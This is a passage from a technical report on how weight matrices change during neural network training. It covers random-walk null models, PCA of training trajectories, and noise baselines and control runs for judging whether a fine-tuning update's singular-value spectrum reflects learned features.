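Trained weights can have outliers below the bulk as well as above it. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, examined the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. They adjusted the Marchenko–Pastur bulk to each matrix's variance. This may be partly why they describe many of these matrices as a bulk with outliers, while Lauditi and colleagues do not.

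They compared each right singular vector with the main directions of variation in the layer's real inputs. In one BERT matrix of width 768, vectors at both ends of the spectrum had a best-match cosine above 0.5, compared with roughly 0.12 expected by chance. The match was much weaker inside the bulk. In Pythia, the directions with the largest singular values already matched the inputs after 1,000 updates, while those with the smallest matched them only later in training.

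Staats and colleagues confirmed that the small singular values mattered by setting a tenth of all singular values to zero at a time, in all of Pythia's matrices of one type. In the matrices that expand and contract the representation between attention layers, zeroing the smallest tenth hurt the model's predictions more than zeroing a tenth from the middle.

An outlier can appear below the bulk only if the bulk starts above zero. The bulk of a square matrix reaches down to zero, but in the 4096 by 1024 example it starts at 0.5, and halving the response to one input pattern produces a singular value of about 0.41. In ΔW, the same change is a rank-one signal of strength 0.5, which would be near the top of the spectrum. Looking only at the largest singular values is therefore safer for ΔW than for W_t.

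Staats and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values. When they removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning it on a question-answering task, its accuracy was unaffected. When they removed them after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. But fine-tuning could repair the damage in the first case, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning normally stores its changes in the small singular values. Examining the singular values of ΔW for the fine-tuned model would test this more directly.

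Even a bulk that looks completely random can be necessary for a network's accuracy. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest 20% of singular values significantly lowered the test accuracy of a lazy network trained on CIFAR-10, but had a negligible effect on an ordinary network. The lazy network's later layers had learned to use its random features as they were, so the information was in how the layers matched rather than in a visible change to any one layer.

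## How far and in what pattern weights move by chance

If the gradients in the running example were pure noise, AdamW would still move the weights by about 96% of their initial norm in 10,000 steps. The path would also look low-dimensional, with most of its variance in two or three directions. We therefore need a null model of how weights move to decide whether a measured distance or trajectory is evidence of feature learning. The simplest is a free random walk, and adding momentum, a steady push or a confining loss can make it more realistic.

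### A free walk under Adam

Suppose every gradient entry is independent noise with mean zero and constant standard deviation. Adam's denominator √V settles near that standard deviation, so the size of the gradient cancels and the learning rate alone sets the scale of the movement. Without momentum, each step moves an entry by about η, up or down at random. The squares of independent steps add, so after D steps the typical distance per entry is

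√(D·η²) = η√D.

In the running example, η is 0.0003, so a random walk of 10,000 steps typically moves each entry by 0.0003 × √10,000, or 0.03. The initial entries have standard deviation 1/32, so the relative distance is 0.03 × 32, or 0.96. This holds for d_F, and also for d₂ if the noise is independent across entries. The calculation leaves out weight decay.

Momentum changes the individual steps but hardly affects the total distance over a long run. With a momentum parameter of 0.9, averaging shrinks each step to about 0.23η but makes neighbouring steps point in similar directions. Each gradient contributes 0.1 of its value to the first step, 0.09 to the next, 0.081 to the one after, and so on. These contributions sum to 1, so the two effects cancel over many steps. The distance is 62% of η√D after 10 steps, 95% after 100 and over 99% after 1,000.

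If the learning rate varies, η√D becomes the square root of the sum of each step's squared learning rate. A linear decay to zero over the 10,000 steps lowers the relative distance from 0.96 to 0.55. For plain gradient descent, the distance also depends on the gradient's size, so we also have to measure the noise in each entry.

A feature can be hard to detect from the Frobenius norm alone. The free walk has a norm of 30.72 after 10,000 steps, and adding a rank-one feature of strength 1, perpendicular to the noise, raises it only to 30.74.

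### Steady pushes and confinement

A more realistic walk adds a small constant step, or steady push, to the noise. Statisticians call this a walk with drift, but in this report "drift" means movement that builds no feature. After D steps, the movement from noise has grown as √D and the movement from the push as D, so even a weak push eventually dominates. If the mean gradient in every entry is 1% of the noise, the two contribute equally after 10,000 steps.

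Such a small mean is plausible. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) reports that the mean step in its image classifiers was typically orders of magnitude smaller than the standard deviation of the steps. A nonzero mean step can come from learning, but it can also come from weight decay, which always pulls weights towards zero.

A walk can also be confined. Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient pulls the weights back in proportion to their distance from it. For a quadratic loss with equal curvature in every direction,

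x_t = (1 − α)·x_{t−1} + noise,

where x is the position relative to the minimum and α is the strength of the pull. At first the walk spreads freely. It stops spreading when the pull removes as much squared distance per step as the noise adds, which happens at η/√(α(2 − α)) per entry. With α = 0.001, this is 0.0067, or 21% of the initial weights.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, point out that a confined random walk in a very high-dimensional space practically never returns to the minimum. It wanders over a sphere around the minimum, so the weights keep changing even after their distance from the minimum has levelled off.

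The table gives the relative distance for each null model in the running example. The last column is the share of the path's variance over 10,000 steps that lies along its first principal component. The confined walk starts at the minimum.

| Null model | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free walk | 0.30 | 0.96 | 3.0 | 61% |
| Momentum 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 3.0 | 61% |
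| Steady push, 1% of the noise | 0.32 | 1.36 | 10 | 74% |
| Confined, α = 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | about 20% |

Real losses curve more steeply in some directions than in others. The random walk stops spreading early in the steep directions, while it is still spreading freely in the flat ones. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that the flat directions then account for most of the path's variance, even if there are relatively few of them. The weights can therefore be confined in most directions while their path still looks like a free random walk.

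### Why a random path looks low-dimensional

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. For checkpoints, PCA is applied to the trajectory matrix, whose rows are W_t − W_0, after subtracting the average row from each row. Each component's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

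Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove that for a free walk, the share of the k-th component approaches

6 / (π²k²)

when the number of steps is large and the number of dimensions is much larger still. The first three components hold 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Six are enough for 90% and 61 for 99%, whether the walk has a million dimensions or a billion.

The argument has three steps:

1. Random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With steps of length 1, the inner product of the positions at times s and t is therefore just the number of steps they have in common, the smaller of s and t. The table of inner products has almost no randomness left.
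2. The inverse of this table takes second differences along the run, with the sign reversed. Applied to the curve cos(πkt/n), where n is the number of steps, it returns the same curve multiplied by about (πk/n)². The cosines are therefore the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues (n/πk)².
3. The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives the formula.

The proof also determines the shape of the path. The walk follows half a cosine wave along the first component and a full wave along the second. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components also give Lissajous curves, the smooth curves that two oscillations of different frequencies trace together. The parabola turns halfway through the run, and someone could easily mistake the turn for a change of phase in training. A quick check is to repeat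 the analysis on a different stretch of checkpoints, because the turning point of a random walk moves to the middle of the new stretch.

The noise must spread across many more dimensions than there are steps, but it does not have to be Gaussian or equally strong in every direction. Simulations of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. Momentum of 0.9 over 1,000 steps mainly weakens the components beyond about the 30th, which hold little variance anyway.

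A bend in a PCA plot needs support from another measurement. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, applied PCA to the outputs of networks that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, some paths bent towards one known solution before heading to another. They caution that PCA of time series requires care, but they had other evidence. They calculated both solutions separately before projecting them onto the plot, and the networks' error on new kinds of problem fell and then rose again.

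### How trained networks compare

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared two trained models with their theory. One was a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, trained for 10,000 steps to 29.1% validation accuracy. The other was ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps to 71.5%. They recorded the weights at every step for 1,500 steps each at the beginning, middle and end of training. For the ResNet, they first projected the weights onto 30,000 random directions to make PCA feasible.

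The linear model moved more directly than a free walk at first. By the middle of training, its variance was spread more evenly over the components after the first, as in a confined walk. The ResNet closely matched a free walk, except that its first component held more variance than predicted, especially near the end, as in a walk with a strong steady push. The ResNet's plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to Lissajous curves.

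The ResNet was clearly learning, so a path that resembles a random walk is not evidence that a network has learned nothing. Most of the movement can be noise while a small, consistent part accounts for the learning.

These values make reports of low-dimensional training less surprising. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) found that three or four components captured 90% of the variance in the training paths of attention matrices with 16,384 weights each. A free walk needs six, so the real paths were somewhat straighter, but noise alone would produce most of the apparent collapse from 16,384 dimensions. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) studied the paths of a single input vector trained to make a language model reproduce a text. These paths needed 30 to 100 components for 99% of the variance, a range that includes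 the free walk's 61. The same study found that equally good solutions reached from one starting point with different learning rates were far apart and nearly orthogonal, so the low dimension was a property of each path rather than of the set of solutions.

In the grokking runs described earlier, the first component held 68–83% of the variance, which Xu found was 5 to 20 standard deviations above the share for a random walk. A gap of that many standard deviations can still be small, and it doesn't do much to identify the cause. In simulations of a free walk of a 128 by 128 matrix, the first component's share has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points, so an excess of two points is already about seven standard deviations. A steady push would explain shares of 68–83% if, by the end of the run, it had moved the weights 0.7 to 1.7 times as far as the noise had. These runs also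 used strong weight decay, which by itself would shrink the initial weights by 95% in 3,000 steps. Runs without decay had moderately high shares too, so decay can't be the only cause.

Higher shares are harder to attribute to noise. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports 90–97% for networks that grokked three tasks at once. Shares that high would require a push 2.5 to 5 times as large as the noise. But a push can strengthen or fade during a run without a fixed relation to grokking. According to *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), the first share on the Dyck task started to fall from about 87% before the network grokked and had fallen to about 52% afterwards. On the SCAN task, it kept rising through grokking.

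### Movement slower than a free walk

Before these comparisons, Hoffer and colleagues had reported that weights diffuse more slowly than a free walk. They trained image classifiers, mainly a ResNet-44, and found that during the initial phase at a high learning rate, the distance from initialization grew as the logarithm of the number of steps for every batch size they tried. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the distance grows by a factor of 3.2 in a free walk but only 1.3 under logarithmic growth.

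They explained this with a model from physics, a random walk on a random landscape. To travel a distance d, the weights must cross barriers whose height increases with d, and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. If the height is proportional to d, the time is about e^d, so the distance grows as log t.

The logarithmic curve is limited evidence for barriers, because growth also slows on a quadratic loss with a wide range of curvatures, which has no barriers, as one direction after another reaches its limit. Hoffer and colleagues argued that networks trained with large batches generalize worse because they take fewer steps and so travel less far. When they matched the number of steps and adjusted the learning rate, the difference in generalization disappeared. *The Limit of the Batch Size* (2020) found that this remedy fails for huge batches. Longer training lowered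 the training loss but did not reach the baseline's test accuracy, so greater distance is not enough for good generalization.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, made a direct comparison with η√D in a much larger network, OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. The learning rate was 0.0003, as in the running example, and constant after a short warm-up. He measured the three matrices of the feed-forward block in layer 12:

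| Gap between checkpoints | Distance divided by η√D |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.51–0.67 |
| 20,000–30,000 steps, early in training | 0.65 |
| 20,000–30,000 steps, late in training | 0.30 |

Wilam concludes that successive steps partly cancel and that the weights move as a walk confined to a tightening region. The late value supports this better than the early ones. In a confined walk, the ratio should fall as the gap gets longer, but early in training it was about the same at 1,000 steps as at 20,000 or more. A free walk with steps of roughly 0.6η would produce this. If the step size stayed constant, the fall from 0.65 to 0.30 doesn't depend on its exact value. In that case, the late value fits a pull that makes the weights lose their dependence on their earlier position over roughly 5,000 steps. Late checkpoints only 1,000 steps apart would help distinguish confinement from smaller steps,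 but the published checkpoints are closely spaced only in the first 4% of training.

The region was probably not centred on the early weights, because the Frobenius norms of the three matrices grew by 81–89% during training. The release doesn't specify the optimizer or weight decay, and the measurement covers one layer of one model.

Wilam also identified the neurons that responded most strongly to particular pieces of Python grammar, such as a "for" loop. The distance their rows in the weight matrices moved was within 1.4% of the distance for random rows in the same layer. In this layer, then, knowing how far a neuron's weights moved was almost no help in telling whether it carried one of these features.

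### Comparing a run with simulated walks

The formulas assume equal step sizes and many checkpoints, so for a real run it is safer to simulate. For each weight matrix:

1. Subtract each checkpoint from the next and record the length of every displacement. Keep the checkpoints at least 100 steps apart so that momentum has little effect.
2. Replace each displacement with one of the same length in a random direction, in the original order. This preserves the effect of the learning-rate schedule.
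3. Add the random displacements up to get a simulated path.
4. Compute the statistic exactly as for the real run, with the same window and centring. If the real analysis picked a direction from the final checkpoint, pick one again from each simulated final checkpoint.
5. Repeat this 999 times and find where the real value ranks among the simulated ones.

Random directions spread the noise evenly over all weights, but real gradients don't. A useful variant keeps the observed displacements between neighbouring checkpoints but multiplies each by +1 or −1 at random. This preserves any unevenness in the noise and removes only the consistency between displacements. It cannot detect a feature that formed entirely between two neighbouring checkpoints.

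If the run differs from a free walk, the average distance the weights move between checkpoints can help show which other walk fits. When the number of training steps between checkpoints doubles, this distance grows by a factor of 1.4 in a free walk and by up to 2 in a walk with a steady push. In a confined walk, it stops growing.

For example, suppose a run has 100 displacements of length 1. A free walk would end about 10 from its start, but this run ends 14 away, and its first component holds 74% of the variance. Both values are far outside the free-walk distribution, so the run contains a consistent direction. They don't show that the network's movement changed, because a steady push that covers a distance of 10, combined with noise that covers another 10 at a right angle to it, also ends at √200, or about 14, and gives a first share of 74%. If σ₁ of ΔW triples within a few hundred steps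 of such a run, the simulations should include this push, so that the jump has to exceed what the push and noise produce together.

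## How to build noise baselines and control runs for an update's spectrum

Gradient noise alone could give the accumulated update in the running example a stable rank of 10, whereas a Gaussian matrix of the same shape has a stable rank of 256. So an update more concentrated than Gaussian noise is only weak evidence of a feature. Stricter baselines use the difference between two trained models, the run's checkpoint differences with random signs, or control runs on data with nothing useful to learn.

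### Random matrices of the same shape

The easiest baseline to compute is a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with the same shape and Frobenius norm as ΔW. For an m by n matrix, its stable rank is close to

mn / (√m + √n)²,

which is a quarter of the width if the matrix is square. A 4096 by 1024 matrix has as many singular values as the running example, but its baseline is 455 instead of 256, so every weight matrix needs a baseline of its own shape.

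The difference between two independent initializations of the same network has almost the same stable rank as a Gaussian matrix. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf found that the mean stable rank was 43.6% of the maximum for these differences and 43.4% for Gaussian matrices. A ΔW this close to the Gaussian baseline may mean that W_0 came from the wrong random seed.

A Gaussian baseline with the same Frobenius norm as the update sets the edge of the noise too high when features hold much of that norm. Suppose ΔW contains noise of norm 8, whose bulk ends at 0.5, and ten features of strength 2. Its total norm is √(64 + 40), or 10.2, and a Gaussian matrix of that norm has its edge at 0.64. A direction with singular value 0.6 would then be mistaken for noise. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compares two ways of estimating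 the noise level from the bulk itself. Of the 1,024 singular values of one layer's weights, 51 and 47 were above the edge by the two methods' estimates after training on MNIST, but 226 and 260 were after training on CIFAR-10, where the bulk fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law less well.

*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) relies more heavily on Gaussian noise. It models a fine-tuning update as a low-rank signal plus a residual that behaves like independent noise, and scores how closely the residual's singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. A close match doesn't show that the residual is useless, because the score doesn't depend on the residual's directions. The lazy CIFAR-10 network described earlier, for example, needed the random-looking bulk of its update.

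### Fine-tuning updates compared with noise

Altaf's preprint of October 2026 compares several rank measures with noise and adds control runs. He is an independent researcher and the sole author, and he trained on a single graphics card with 6 GB of memory. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on four datasets, with just under two million tokens per pass and three passes over each:

- 10,000 instructions with answers (supervised fine-tuning)
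- Wikipedia articles
- Python code
- the Wikipedia articles with the words of each article in random order

He used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00002 and no weight decay. He then trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. In a control run, he swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs.

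The table gives the averages over Qwen's attention and feed-forward matrices. Both rank measures are percentages of the maximum rank.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Stable rank | Energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction update | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia update | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Code update | 97.5% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Scrambled-text update | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| DPO update | 96.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
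| DPO update, half swapped | 96.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Base model's weights | 97.6% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Noise | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

The instruction update's rank is 2% below that of noise when measured by threshold count, 12% by entropy effective rank, 25% by the 90% energy rank, 50% by participation ratio and 78% by stable rank. Altaf writes that he first took the high threshold count to mean that the update was diffuse. In SmolLM2 the instruction update was even more concentrated, with a stable rank of 2.5% compared with 35.4% for noise.

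He found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. The threshold counts were 91–99% of the maximum, while the stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise. The average number of singular values above the Gaussian edge per matrix ranged from 22 to 243 across the pairs, so a single outlier doesn't explain the result.

The kind of data had little effect on the shape of the update in Qwen. Training on about 2.7 times as much code raised the stable rank from 9.4% to 11.4%, a larger change than any difference between instructions, Wikipedia and code. A control run should therefore match the length of training. Altaf could match either the number of tokens or the number of steps, but not both, because the code files were longer. In SmolLM2, the differences between datasets were small but much larger than those between two seeds.

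Effective rank barely distinguishes an update from noise, and it is also a poor cutoff for editing an update. Timber, an editing method that Altaf tested, shrinks every direction beyond the update's effective rank. In Qwen3-0.6B, this left 98.9% of the update's energy untouched and had no measurable effect on accuracy on 1,319 maths problems. Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised accuracy on those problems from 62.3% to 65.8%, but probably lowered it on a science benchmark.

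### Unrelated checkpoints that look like a fine-tune

Altaf found a harder baseline than noise when he accidentally compared two unrelated models from the OLMo 2 1B release. He subtracted the main version of the base model from the instruction-tuned version, and the result resembled an ordinary fine-tuning update, with a mean stable rank of 7.7%, compared with 33.6% for noise. The cosine between the two models' weights was 0.00, so they did not start from the same initialization. The instruction-tuned model's real parent was a checkpoint from a later stage of training, which the developers had published separately. The cosine between those two was 0.995, and the real update had a stable rank of 8.0%.

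The difference looks structured because trained weights are concentrated. Suppose two unrelated matrices have the same norm, each with a stable rank of 50, and their leading directions are at right angles. Their difference has twice the squared Frobenius norm of either matrix but nearly the same largest singular value, so its stable rank is about 100. At width 1024, this is still far below the 256 of Gaussian noise.

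The cosine between checkpoints is therefore worth computing before any decomposition, including for networks trained from scratch. In the running example, the weights still have a cosine of about 0.72 with W_0 after a free walk of 10,000 steps, whereas two unrelated random matrices of this size have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero.

### Rounding errors from 16-bit weights

Many released models store their weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits. Between 1/32 and 1/16, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.00024 apart, so rounding can change a weight in that range by up to 0.00012.

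The error is worse if the training program keeps the weights in bf16, because rounding then cancels every step smaller than half the spacing. At Altaf's learning rate, if no step exceeds 0.00002, only weights smaller than about 0.008 can change. In the running example, 80% of the entries would stay at their initial values. In Altaf's first runs, which used bf16 weights, 77–98% of the weights never changed. He discarded those runs and switched to 32-bit weights, after which at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same.

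Rounding only the saved files adds a small noise matrix to ΔW. For two checkpoints of the running example with independent rounding errors, this noise has a Frobenius norm of about 0.075 and a largest singular value of about 0.005. If training added only a rank-one feature of strength 0.1, the rounded ΔW has a threshold count of about 750 instead of the true rank of 1, but its stable rank is only 1.6. Rounding therefore mainly affects measures that count small singular values.

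Altaf simulated this rounding error for the released models. In OLMo 2, only 13% of the singular values of the DPO update and 3% of those of the reinforcement-learning update were above the largest one that rounding could produce. Both updates were less than half a percent of the size of the weights, and 39% and 52% of their entries, respectively, were exactly zero. Counting exact zeros takes one line of code and should come before any claim about a small update's rank.

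### Control runs with little or nothing to learn

The scrambled text produced the most concentrated update in both models, with a single direction holding 9% of the energy in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2. Scrambling removes grammar, but the model can still learn which words are common and, because Altaf shuffled only within each article, which words occur together. The model may also have to unlearn its reliance on word order, which could require a large, consistent change, though he did not test this. He did find that the leading direction favours common words, but the same was true of other updates. He ran the scrambled-text control only once per model and leaves the result unexplained. Even so, the result shows that a low stable rank can't serve as a measure of how much useful structure a model has learned.

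The preference control shows that a model can also learn something that doesn't show up in the spectrum. On about 190 unseen pairs, the DPO model favoured the preferred response 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the control with half its pairs swapped. Yet the two updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank.

Their directions were also similar. The subspace overlap for the top 16 left singular vectors was 0.27 between the DPO run and the control, 0.28 between two DPO runs with different seeds, and about 0.04 for random subspaces. He concludes that learning the preferences contributed almost nothing to the shape or the directions. The evidence about directions is weaker because the control used the same pairs as the DPO run, while the two DPO runs used different samples. Sharing data may have raised the first overlap enough to hide any drop caused by removing the preferences.

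Random labels also leave structure in a network trained from scratch. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) proves this for the first layer when the inputs are Gaussian. Neither the initial weights nor the labels have a preferred direction, so only the inputs can supply one. On average over runs, the trained weights must therefore vary along the principal components of the inputs, and the same argument applies to ΔW. In experiments on real images, the first-layer weights also aligned with the data.

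This structure can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained an image classifier on 20,000 images with random labels, reset the norms of its weights to their initial values, and then trained it on other images. It learned faster than a new network, but it learned more slowly when they used a different initial scale and number of random classes. So if the leading direction of a first-layer update matches the main direction of the data, the network may have learned nothing about the labels.

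*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) provides a useful template for such controls. Gogulapati trained a network with five hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST under three conditions: correct labels, labels shuffled once, and labels reshuffled before every pass. For each of five seeds, all three runs started from the same initial weights and saw the images in the same order. He measured the leading singular value of the weights of 128 neurons in the third hidden layer, without subtracting the initial weights W_0.

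| Labels | Accuracy on assigned training labels | Test accuracy | Final weight norm | Leading singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.5% | 89.4% | 129 | 9.1 |
| Shuffled once | 67.9% | 10.3% | 136 | 8.4 |
| Reshuffled every pass | 10.0% | 10.0% | 34 | 3.0 |

Memorizing arbitrary labels made the weights slightly larger than learning the real task did, and the leading singular values were similar in the two runs. Only the run with changing labels looks clearly different, but it is a poor noise baseline. In the last pass its weights moved by only 0.08, and weight decay alone would have moved them by 0.07. With AdamW at this learning rate, noisy gradients in every weight would have moved them by about 18, so the network had probably stopped passing gradients to most of its weights. The weights in a control run have to keep moving throughout training, so we should plot its step sizes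 next to those of the real run.

### Why gradient noise is not Gaussian

Structure in the inputs also appears in gradient noise. In plain gradient descent, as explained earlier, each example contributes a multiple of g hᵀ to the update. Suppose these contributions have random signs, so no consistent signal accumulates, and one direction v accounts for 10% of the inputs' squared length. Then v also accounts for about 10% of the update's squared Frobenius norm. The squared spectral norm is at least that large, so the stable rank is at most about 10. Adam's division by √V can weaken this effect but may not remove it.

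Singular values also influence one another as noise accumulates. If noise moves every entry of a square matrix independently by a standard deviation of s per step, the k-th singular value changes on average by

s² Σ_{j≠k} σ_k / (σ_k² − σ_j²)

per step, on top of a random movement of size s. Smaller singular values push σ_k up and larger ones push it down, and the push is strongest between close neighbours. Processes of this kind are known as Dyson Brownian motion. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, derive an equation of this form that also includes the gradient of the loss. Their published repulsion term is half as large as the one above, which would make the squared Frobenius norm of a large square matrix grow at only about half the correct rate.

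Repulsion can make a leading singular value rise without any new learning. If a feature in ΔW stays at strength 0.5 while the Frobenius norm of the noise grows from 0 to 16, the largest singular value doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. Adding up the repulsion from the whole bulk gives the c²/θ term in the earlier formula for an outlier's position.

Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, showed how noise spreads the squared singular values of a weight matrix. In plain stochastic gradient descent, the average update from the loss gradient is proportional to the learning rate, and the variance of the noise is proportional to the squared learning rate divided by the batch size. Once these two effects balance, the spread depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. They confirmed this in a small probabilistic model with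 a 10 by 10 weight matrix, training 7,500 copies for each setting. The target had pairs of equal values, but noise always separated the learned values, by an average distance proportional to the square root of that ratio. Quadrupling the learning rate at a fixed batch size would double the gap. Because noise separates even equal values, a gap between two singular values is not evidence that they belong to different features.

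AdamW changes this relation because it rescales the gradients. Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, trained a language model of 210,000 parameters with AdamW and measured its 64 by 16 attention matrices. The spacing between neighbouring squared singular values still followed random matrix theory, even though 15–25% of the spectrum had moved into a tail. The variance fitted to the bulk rose from 1/3 to as much as about 1, which would raise the edge by a factor of up to 1.7, so an edge calculated from the initial weights would be too low for the trained ones. The authors suggest the increase may reflect further randomization.

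All these equations assume that noise is equally strong in every direction. Olsen and colleagues used theirs to predict the top eight singular values of one layer in an image classifier. The predictions were close for about 300 batches and then began to deviate. They hypothesize that noise acts more strongly along directions that already have large singular values, but leave testing this to future work. They also treat a correlation between the repulsion and the other measured terms as proof that the noise is aligned. The correlation doesn't prove this, because the other terms in their equation add up to the repulsion plus noise, so they would be correlated with the repulsion even if the noise were the same in all directions.

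We can avoid most of these assumptions by computing the singular values of the random-sign walks from the previous section, which reuse the run's own steps. A feature that reaches strength 1 in 100 equal increments contributes only about 0.1 to the walk's end point. However, any other consistent contribution to the steps, including weight decay, shrinks by the same factor, so we cannot tell the cause from singular values that exceed this baseline.

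### Which control tests which explanation

| Control | What it keeps from the real run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian matrix | Shape and norm of ΔW | Independent noise of equal strength in every entry |
| Simulated rounding error | Size and storage format of the weights | Low numerical precision |
| Two unrelated trained models | Architecture and typical structure of trained weights | Wrong reference checkpoint |
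| Random signs on checkpoint differences | Sizes and directions of the movements | Uneven gradient noise |
| Second seed | Task and training settings | Chance variation between runs |
| Random labels or scrambled text | Input statistics, optimizer and number of steps | Effects of fitting any targets on this kind of data |
| Half-swapped preferences | Prompts, responses and number of steps | Effects of preference training other than the learned preference |

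The Gaussian, rounding and random-sign baselines and the cosine check for unrelated checkpoints require no training. If ΔW passes these, a second seed is a sensible next run because it shows how much the results vary between seeds, and a difference from the other controls has to be larger than that. Runs with random labels or scrambled text should use the same initial weights, learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the real run, and we should compare them with it at matching checkpoints as well as at the end.

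These comparisons of singular values don't test whether the directions are useful. Altaf repeated his noise test on Qwen3-0.6B with an update that had the same singular values as the real post-training update but random directions, and accuracy on the school maths problems again collapsed, to 5.8%. The singular values of that update exceed the Gaussian baseline by as much as those of the real one. To find out whether a leading direction is a feature, we have to remove or restore it and measure what the network can then do.

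## How weight decay and normalization keep weights turning

A random walk moves away from its starting point without limit, but weight decay prevents this in most real training runs. The weights settle at a roughly constant norm while their direction keeps turning, a steady state called rotational equilibrium (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024, *Rotational Equilibrium*). The weights then gradually lose almost all resemblance to their initial values, even if the network learns nothing. So a large distance from initialization late in a long run could be due to noise alone.

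### Why a normalized matrix has no meaningful scale

Many networks follow a weight matrix with a normalization layer, which divides the outputs by their overall size. If we double every weight in the matrix at initialization, its outputs double, but normalization cancels the doubling. The network still computes the same function, although d_F is now 100%. Such a matrix is scale-invariant, meaning that the loss satisfies L(cW) = L(W) for every positive number c.

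Scale invariance has two consequences for the gradient. Since moving W along its own direction doesn't change the loss, the gradient has no component in that direction and is perpendicular to W. And since a larger matrix needs a larger change to turn by the same angle, the gradient shrinks as the matrix grows:

⟨W, ∇L(W)⟩ = 0  and  ∇L(cW) = ∇L(W)/c.

For example, suppose the loss is the first entry of w/‖w‖. At w = (3, 4), the loss is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096). Its inner product with w is 0.384 − 0.384, or 0. At w = (6, 8), the loss is still 0.6 and the gradient is half as large.

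The type of normalization determines which weights are scale-invariant. Batch normalization rescales each hidden unit separately, so every row of W is scale-invariant. Layer normalization rescales all the units together, so only W as a whole is scale-invariant. In most Transformers the normalization comes before the matrix, so scale invariance is only approximate. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, point out that a learned gain between the normalization and W can offset a change in W's scale, because multiplying W by c and dividing the gain by c leaves the function unchanged.

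### How decay balances the growth

A step perpendicular to W always increases its norm. By Pythagoras, a plain gradient step with gradient g adds η²‖g‖² to the squared norm. Without weight decay, the norm of a scale-invariant matrix therefore keeps growing, and each step turns the matrix by a smaller angle.

Weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖² from the squared norm per step. Let G be the norm the gradient would have if W had norm 1, so that ‖g‖ = G/‖W‖. Growth and decay balance at the norm N for which

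2ηλN² = η²G²/N²,  so  N = (ηG²/2λ)^(1/4).

At this norm, each step turns the matrix by an angle of about

η‖g‖/N = ηG/N² = √(2ηλ).

G cancels, so the rotation per step depends only on the learning rate and the decay coefficient. The norm falls when it is above N, because decay outweighs growth, and rises when it is below N.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, prove that the norm converges to this value exponentially fast if the average of G² is stable and its fluctuations are limited. They emphasize that training doesn't have to converge first. The weights keep rotating even after the norm settles. With momentum α, the angle becomes √(2ηλ/(1 + α)), and the network approaches equilibrium 1/(1 − α) times faster at the same learning rate, which is ten times faster for α = 0.9.

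### The same balance under AdamW

AdamW divides out the size of the gradient, so its equilibrium norm doesn't depend on G. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi derive it for a random walk, in which gradient noise dominates every update. Momentum complicates the geometry because each step also contains older gradients, which were perpendicular to older weights. They avoid this problem by adding up everything that one gradient contributes to the current and later steps. For a matrix with C entries, this total has squared norm η²C and is on average perpendicular to W. The squared norm of the matrix therefore follows

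‖W‖² ← (1 − ηλ)²‖W‖² + η²C,

which settles at

‖W‖ = √(ηC/2λ).

As in the free walk, momentum makes each single step smaller than this total. With momentum parameter β, the squared norm of a step is η²C(1 − β)/(1 + β). Dividing by the equilibrium norm gives the rotation per step,

√(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)).

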